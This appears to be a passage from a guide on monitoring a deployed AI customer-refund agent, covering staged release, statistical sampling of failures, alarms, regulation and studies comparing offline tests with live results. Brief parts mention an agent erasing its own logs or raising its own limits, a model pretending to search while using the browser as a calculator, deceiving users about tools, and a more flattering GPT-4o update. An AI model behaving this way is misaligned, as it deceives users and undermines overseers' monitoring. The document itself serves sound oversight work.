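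For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing each version only if it finds at least as many fractures as the last on a fixed set of images. If the maker later wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would probably have to apply for authorisation again. Companies that sell such devices in the United States must have authorisation, but the plan is optional.

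The retailer could write a similar plan for its agent. Corrections to email wording might need only the 300 cases. A new returns period might need updated test cases and a week of copied traffic. A new model or tool would send the agent back to the first stage.

US banks have long used statistical models to assess loans and detect fraud, and their regulators have advised them on the risks since well before language models. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under this guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as predicted loan defaults with real ones. Banks then keep monitoring the model because products, clients and markets change.

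If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies recommend explaining its limitations to the people concerned and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. They also want experts to criticize models, and those experts should be independent enough to be objective and influential enough to bring about changes. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the code and data are secret. A bank can't fully inspect such a model, so comparing its outputs with real outcomes matters more.

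The guidance is not binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank with a refund agent would have to work out suitable controls from its general risk policies. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

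The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a non-binding report on monitoring AI systems in use, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based it on three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of the research. The report sets out gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. In a summary of the report, the consultancy iason lists difficulties such as detecting drift, obtaining reliable correct answers for comparison and combining logs from separate systems.

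A retailer with a refund agent is therefore free to verify it only once. The AI Act and the bank guidance are evidence that regulators now consider validation before use insufficient for important systems. They are weaker evidence that continued verification works for agents, since most of the AI Act's duties haven't taken effect and the bank agencies excluded agents from their guidance.

### Objections to continued verification

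Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, so some customers are harmed first. Releasing the agent to a small share of customers at first reduces this harm. Suppose staff can check 100 conversations a day and stop the agent once they have found three failures. If the agent fails in 1% of conversations, they need to check about 300, which takes three days. After a full release, the agent handles 6,000 conversations in that time and fails in about 60. If it is released to 5% of customers, it handles 300 conversations, all of which staff can check, and fails in about three.

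Limits in ordinary code reduce the harm further. At the 5% stage, 100 refunds of $40 add up to $4,000 a day. The harness could refuse any refund above $100 and stop the agent after it has paid out $5,000 in a day. A normal day's refunds would stay under that cap, but an agent that suddenly gave every customer $100 would be stopped after 50 refunds. Neither measure protects the first customer affected by a fault, so the objection still holds for failures that are unacceptable even once.

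A manager under pressure to launch may also use monitoring as an excuse to release a weak version, promising to catch any problems in production. This is tempting because monitoring does make an early release less risky. Live trials can even lead a company towards a mistake, as they did when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

The retailer can make this harder by keeping its 98% gate and setting the conditions for each stage before any customer uses the agent. Otherwise, a manager who sees 43 failures can decide afterward that the limit is 50. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should have the authority to stop the agent. Exceptions for urgent business needs, like the one in the bank guidance, need particular care because almost any launch date can seem urgent to a project team.

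Human review is also expensive and imperfect. If it takes two minutes to check a refund and a reviewer costs $25 an hour, reviewing all 2,000 daily refunds takes about 67 hours a day and costs $50,000 a month. At a 1% failure rate and $15 per failure, the failures would cost $9,000 a month without review, and reviewers would still miss some of them. Checking 100 refunds a day costs $2,500 a month. Having people approve every small refund indefinitely is therefore a poor use of money, and continued verification gives the retailer a safe way to stop.

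Reviewers will miss some wrong refunds, just as the two people who checked the coffee-ordering agent missed defects. The retailer can estimate how many by mixing 50 refunds known to be wrong into the reviewers' work. If they catch 35, their detection rate is about 70%, so 12 failures found in live conversations suggest that about 17 occurred. This method will underestimate the failures if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. Even an imperfect reviewer gives the manager more information than waiting for complaints would.

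Privacy is harder to deal with. Customers may mention an illness, a divorce or a new address when they ask for a refund, and they may not expect a stranger to read these details. Companies can't dismiss the problem by citing a duty to monitor, because the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended AI Act includes a provision applying EU data-protection law to personal data that companies process under the Act.

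The retailer can limit what reviewers see. A random sample of 100 conversations a day exposes about 5% of customers, and software can remove names and card numbers first. Some checks don't require anyone to read conversations. For instance, when a returned item reaches the warehouse, a program can compare it with the order the agent refunded. This check wouldn't help with the cracked kettle if the customer didn't have to send it back.

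If an agent discusses medical symptoms or legal trouble, reviewing even a small sample of its conversations without consent may be too intrusive. The company could then review only the conversations of users who agree to it. These users may differ from the others, which would make the measured failure rate less reliable, so the agent should have less freedom to act alone.

### Actions that need a strict check beforehand

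Continued verification depends on finding a failure in time to correct it. If the agent refunds the wrong kettle, the retailer can pay the missing $15 and apologise. Recovering money sent to a stranger's bank account is harder, and if the agent reveals one customer's home address to another, the retailer can't undo it.

Passing a test suite isn't enough for such actions either. Suppose the agent deletes 100 customer accounts a month at the owners' request, and the retailer could accept one wrong deletion in ten years. That is an error rate of one in 12,000. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 36,000 clean test cases to support a claim that the agent meets that rate, and it has 300.

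Each action of this kind therefore needs its own check before it takes effect. A program should do the check when the rule is exact. For example, the harness can refuse to send a refund to any account other than the one that paid for the order, whatever the language model concludes from the conversation. If the decision calls for judgment, a person should look at the order and the customer's own words before approving the action, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

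The retailer can sometimes make the action reversible instead. It could hide a deleted account for 30 days before erasing it, and email the owner at once. A wrong deletion then only inconveniences the owner, and the retailer can relax the approvals in stages as it does for small refunds. A payment to a new bank account could wait two days for the same reason. A disclosure of personal data cannot be undone, because the recipient may read it immediately.

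Outside retail, the same reasoning calls for a check before an agent changes a patient's medication, transfers a large sum or deletes data that has no backup. It also applies to actions that would weaken the monitoring itself, such as erasing the agent's own logs, raising its own spending limit or changing which conversations staff review. A mistake in one of these actions could hide every later mistake, so a person should have to approve them however well the agent has performed.

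## How to measure an agent's failure rate in production

During the refund agent's staged release, staff checked 3,000 live conversations and found nine failures. The release manager recorded a failure rate of 0.3%, or 180 failures a month. Some months later, the provider updated the language model behind the agent, and the rate rose to 2%, or 1,200 failures a month. The retailer hadn't changed anything itself, so its release gate didn't run. Even if the gate had run, the agent could have passed all 300 test cases, because the suite might not have contained the kinds of requests that were now failing.

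### What complaints and error logs miss

If customers report and staff trace 5% of failures, as in the earlier example, the manager hears about nine failures in a normal month and 60 after the update. She would probably notice that jump, so complaints are a useful alarm. But if the updated agent tends to refund too much, hardly anyone will complain, and she may still hear about only nine a month.

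Asking customers for feedback doesn't solve this. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy.

Error logs miss mistakes like the kettle refund. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes how an agent that relies on outdated stored data can make worse decisions while its error rate stays low.

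*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed version only 5% to 10% of traffic at first and watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, 5% of traffic over 48 hours is about 200 conversations, so a version with a 2% failure rate would make about four mistakes. Response times and error rates could still look normal. User feedback could also miss the mistakes, because the agent tells customers to expect their money within five days and few would know yet that the amount was wrong.

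### From a conversation to a failure rate

To measure the rate, the retailer first needs a record of what the agent did and what resulted. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, logs the inputs, outputs, response time and errors of every tool call its support agents make, and masks sensitive details. The retailer should also log the versions of the model, the instructions and the returns policy, so that staff can see which change came before a rise in failures.

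The final effect of an agent's action may only become clear later, for instance when a payment bounces or the customer writes again about the same product. Staff can grade a conversation straight away and correct the grade a week later if the order's records have changed.

Each week, a program picks 500 of the roughly 14,000 conversations at random, each with the same chance. The pool has to include conversations that customers abandoned or that the agent handed to staff, because failures may be more common in them. Reviewers shouldn't swap a long, tedious conversation for a short one, because failures may also be more common in long conversations.

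Grading all 500 by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours a week and cost about $420 at $25 an hour. An automated grader is cheaper, but people have to measure its errors again on live conversations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample in which each run had a known chance of selection.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a language model as a judge. They sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

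The retailer could apply this to the four weekly samples after the update, or 2,000 conversations. Say the grader fails 71 of them and passes 1,929. People check all 71 and confirm 32 failures. They also check a random 400 of the conversations that passed, and find two more failures. Each of those 400 represents 1,929/400, or about 4.82, conversations, so the estimated failure rate is

(32 + 2 × 4.82)/2,000 ≈ 2.1%.

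This replaces the correction formula from the section on graders, because people have now measured both kinds of grader error on current conversations. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 if the same people had checked 471 random conversations without a grader.

Reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict before they reach their own. Even if they had found no failures among the 400, by the rule of three up to 0.75% of the passed conversations could still have been failures.

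One week's sample gives a rougher estimate. If 10 of 500 conversations fail, the measured rate is 2%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or about 1.2 points, even if people grade every conversation correctly. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.8% to 3.2%, but this formula is inaccurate for such small counts, and an exact method gives about 1% to 3.6%.

The manager can now compare this with the 0.3% she recorded at release. That figure was also an estimate, and nine failures in 3,000 conversations are compatible with a rate from 0.14% to 0.57%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the agent has almost certainly got worse, but she can't yet tell whether it fails twice or 20 times as often as before.

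### Setting an alarm

The manager can decide in advance how many failures will trigger an investigation, instead of judging a new interval every week. A weekly sample of 500 contains 1.5 failures on average at the old rate and 10 at the new one. The table assumes that people grade all 500 correctly.

| Failures that trigger the alarm | False alarms if the rate is still 0.3% | Chance of catching a rise to 2% in the first full week | Chance each week of catching a rise to 0.6% |
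|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | One every 15 weeks | 99% | 35% |
| 5 or more | About one a year | 97% | 18% |
| 6 or more | One every four years or so | 93% | 8% |

Five is a reasonable choice. If the update arrives at the start of a week, that week's sample will almost certainly trigger the alarm. By then the agent has failed about 280 times, 238 more than in a normal week. If the update arrives midweek, half the sample predates it, and the chance of an alarm that week is about two in three. The typical delay is therefore about a week, plus the time staff need to grade the sample.

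Smaller changes take longer to detect. A rise to 0.6% adds 180 failures a month, but weekly checks take more than five weeks on average to detect it. The manager could add up four weeks of samples and investigate if they contain 12 or more failures. This has a 54% chance of catching the rise, about the same as four weekly checks (56%), but it lowers the chance of a false alarm from 7% to 2%.

False alarms are also more common if the manager's starting figure was too low. If the agent had been failing 0.5% of the time all along, the weekly alarm would go off about once every nine weeks.

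To save money, reviewers could check only the conversations that the grader flags as failures. If the grader detects 80% of failures, the expected number of confirmed failures rises from 1.2 to 8 a week after the update, and the alarm has a 90% chance of going off in the first full week. If the grader's false-positive rate is 2%, reviewers would read about 11 conversations a week before the update and 18 afterwards, instead of 500. The grader's flags alone would make a poor alarm because about ten a week would be false.

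Repeated checking also makes a wrong estimate more likely. A 95% interval misses the true rate one time in 20, so over 52 independent weekly samples the chance of at least one miss is about 93%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends monitoring with a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often someone checks.

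### Rare but serious failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the agent shows a customer someone else's order once in 10,000 conversations, or six times a month. If staff review 2,000 of the month's 60,000 conversations, they have a 1 − (29/30)⁶, or about 18%, chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 23,600. The automated grader could read all 60,000, but with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag about 1,200 correct conversations along with the few real failures.

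Staff can find serious failures more easily by focusing some of their reviews on conversations where these failures are likely. To show a customer the wrong order, the agent usually has to open someone else's account. The retailer could flag conversations in which the agent opened more than one account or the customer needed a second attempt at the identity check. Say there are 1,000 of these a month and they contain five of the six serious failures. If staff use 500 of their 2,000 reviews on this group, their chance of seeing at least one serious failure rises from 18% to 97%. The other 1,500 reviews are still necessary because the retailer may be wrong about where the risks are.

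Such a sample overrepresents risky conversations. To calculate the overall failure rate, staff have to weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of all conversations, rather than divide total failures by total reviews. This example counts failures of every kind in a month before the update.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Conversations per review | Estimated failures |
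|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 59,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 39.3 | 118 |
| Total | 60,000 | 2,000 | 13 | | 138 |

The weighted failure rate is 138/60,000, or 0.23%. Without weighting it would be 13/2,000, or 0.65%, nearly three times as high. The weighted estimate is imprecise because 118 of the 138 failures are extrapolated from only three that staff found in the larger group. The true number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 345.

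*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same weighting but groups a model's outputs by the model's reported confidence. Inaccurate confidence doesn't bias the result as long as people sample at random within each group, but the grouping helps little if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The retailer can find some mistakes without sampling. A program can check every conversation for a refund larger than the price paid, a second refund for the same order, a refund without an identity check, or access to an account that doesn't belong to the customer the agent verified. These checks have no sampling error, but they cover only rules that someone has written down.

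Another program can compare records that should agree. Each night, it could check the refunds promised in the agent's confirmation emails against the refunds in the orders database and the payments reported by the bank. This would catch the desk-lamp refund that the agent never confirmed, because the promise would have no matching payment. It would also catch money sent to the wrong place, which would show up as a payment with no matching order.

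Neither program would catch the kettle refund, because it broke no written rule and all three records show $35. Only someone who reads the conversation can tell that the customer meant the other kettle. To avoid counting some failures twice in the total, the manager should use the programs' counts for the mistakes they cover and use the sample to estimate only the rest.

### Testing the gate itself

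Once the retailer measures its live failure rate, it can also check whether the 98% gate is useful. For each release, the manager writes down the test score and, a month later, the number of failures in 2,000 randomly selected live conversations. Here is an invented record of six releases.

| Release | Test score | Failures in 2,000 live conversations | Live failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 9 | 0.45% |
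| 2 | 98.7% | 14 | 0.70% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 5 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 16 | 0.80% |
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 0.30% |

If the retailer's limit is a live failure rate of 0.5%, two of the six versions that passed the gate exceeded it. The test scores also did little to identify those two. Release 5 failed only one test case but had the highest live failure rate. The rank correlation between score and live failure rate is −0.14, where −1 would mean that every higher score came with a lower failure rate and 0 would mean that there was no such pattern.

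Six releases are too few for firm conclusions. The true share of unacceptable releases among those that pass could be from about 4% to 78%. With six pairs, even a correlation of −0.8 would not be statistically significant.

Schultzberg (2026), who works at the music service Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that before a company releases updates on test results alone, it has to know whether changes in the score predicted changes in live results across similar past releases, not just whether an automated grader agrees with people. Medical researchers face the same problem, because a blood marker can be linked to survival among patients without predicting whether a drug will help them live longer.

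Random error in either the test results or the live results makes the link between them look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, the test explains 60% of the variation in live results, but a simple analysis of the noisy data would show only 24%. Random error could also be obscuring a useful relationship in the data from the retailer's six releases.

Schultzberg also analysed 183 changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested headlines on its readers. The early measure was only weakly related to the live result, and noise wasn't the explanation because both were precise. Under the resulting rule, every change went to a live test. Headlines are very different from refunds, so this is mainly a warning against assuming that a plausible test will predict results.

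A gate also makes its own errors harder to detect, because versions that score below 98% never reach customers and nobody learns whether they would have done well. The problem is worse if a company releases on scores alone and stops measuring results, because it can't tell when the scores stop predicting them. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random share of the changes that would pass and, if necessary, of those that would fail.

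The retailer already samples conversations after each release, which covers the versions that pass. It can run rejected versions on copied traffic. Running old versions on the same traffic would give the manager more than six points to compare without waiting years for new releases.

A test on copied traffic can still mislead because its requests are fixed, while people change what they ask when a system changes (*When Both Sides Adapt*, 2026). The test can therefore rank two versions of an agent differently from a live trial. For instance, if a new version is good at judging photos of damage, customers may start sending more photos, including blurry ones that it misreads.

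### Turning escaped failures into test cases

When staff find an escaped failure, they should add it to the test suite. For the kettles, they record the two orders, the customer's message and the correct final state, and check that the current version fails the case. Engineers then fix the agent and run the case again. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) proposes a similar cycle of finding, reviewing and repairing failures while a system is in use.

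Staff should also write variations, such as two lamps at different prices or three orders for the same book, and show the engineers only half of them. If the agent passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones, the engineers have fixed the kettle case but not the underlying fault.

As the suite fills up with old failures, its score becomes a less accurate measure of the live failure rate. A version that fails 5% of these unusually difficult cases may fail a much smaller share of customers, and passing them all shows only that a version doesn't repeat known mistakes. The retailer should therefore report this score separately from the score on its hidden set of randomly drawn cases. Once engineers have investigated a hidden case, the retailer can move it into the visible suite and add a new one from recent conversations to the hidden set. It might replace 100 cases this way every three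 months.

A growing suite also costs more to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 past benchmark runs to test ways of estimating results with fewer questions for a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The best method chose each question based on earlier results. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, its estimate was off by about one percentage point on average. She and Lin deployed a simpler method that uses a fixed selection of easy and hard questions.

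### What studies of deployed agents have found

Few studies compare test scores with results in production, and most of those measure whether users were satisfied or kept using the system rather than whether it was right.

Pan and colleagues asked teams how they build and check their agents but didn't measure how often the agents fail. They plan to audit agents directly in later work. Their interviews help explain why data on failure rates is scarce. For example, AI agents that handle insurance may get feedback only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Many teams limit the damage from failures by restricting what the agent can do, and 68% of the deployed agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

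The most encouraging results for a company with a support agent come from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues tested successive versions of an agent that helps customers find out where their bank card is. Each new version started on 1% of traffic. Versions that failed fewer of the offline checks generally had more satisfied customers. The two with the largest improvements failed 20 to 25 percentage points fewer checks than the first version, and their satisfaction scores were 37 points higher. A version that hardly improved on the checks had almost no gain in customer satisfaction.

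There are three reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Nubank used the checks to discard unpromising versions, so the versions most likely to do badly are missing from it. The first version could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff, while later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards. The link may therefore mostly reflect large improvements that any sensible test would detect. On a set of labelled examples, the automated graders agreed with the majority of three analysts only 73% to 89% of the time.

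Improvements of the same size on the checks also corresponded to different changes in satisfaction for different agents. The failure rate of Nubank's debt-management agent on the checks fell by only 3.5 points, but its satisfaction score rose by 40 points. Customers can also be satisfied with an incorrect result, like the customer who said thank you for the wrong refund.

Meta has more data. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with 27 live experiments on an assistant that holds long conversations and uses tools. The test ran each version of the assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 examples and estimated how likely users were to return within six hours. The researchers then used past experiments to convert differences in this score into predicted changes in live use.

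The researchers tried the method on eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons between a new version and the existing one. The raw score predicted the wrong direction in 31 of them, while the converted score never did. They made the predictions before the experiments but decided how to analyse them after seeing the results. The method worked best when the two versions used models of clearly different ability, and less well for the smaller changes that make up much of a company's routine work. It also predicts use, which may include someone coming back within six hours because their refund was wrong.

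Studies that compare fewer versions give less stable results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline tests of a programming assistant with how programmers responded to it. In one phase, higher values on one test were associated with fewer dismissed suggestions (95% interval for the rank correlation, −0.95 to −0.09). In the other phase, the interval was −0.92 to +0.34, so there may have been no relationship. For another pair of measures, the relationship changed direction between phases. The paper treats its results as hypotheses, not as proof that the offline tests can rank versions.

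*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.74 between a grader's correctness scores and live results. But the grader judged business strategies that an agent had proposed, so the result doesn't show how well tests predict an agent's own mistakes.

OpenAI's comparison of predicted and live failure rates is the closest match to the retailer's problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and the same grader checked live conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their main predictions before looking at the live rates.

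Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. When a live rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that had caused trouble before. On the types of banned content they cover, these tests got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the method. A company could therefore improve its score on a suite of known failures without learning whether customers will see fewer of them.

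The new method also has weaknesses. Overall, it did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. Its worst prediction was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Such differences are a serious concern for a refund agent that depends on an orders database and a payment system.

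These predictions were for consumer chat, and the data excluded ChatGPT's business customers. Williams and colleagues also experimented with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent, replaying sessions with a language model that imitated the tools. In one setup, the imitating model could consult the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then misidentified the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had no such access. When GPT-5.4 replayed sessions that it had originally handled itself, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use, but matching a model's own past behaviour is an easier test than predicting how a new model will behave.
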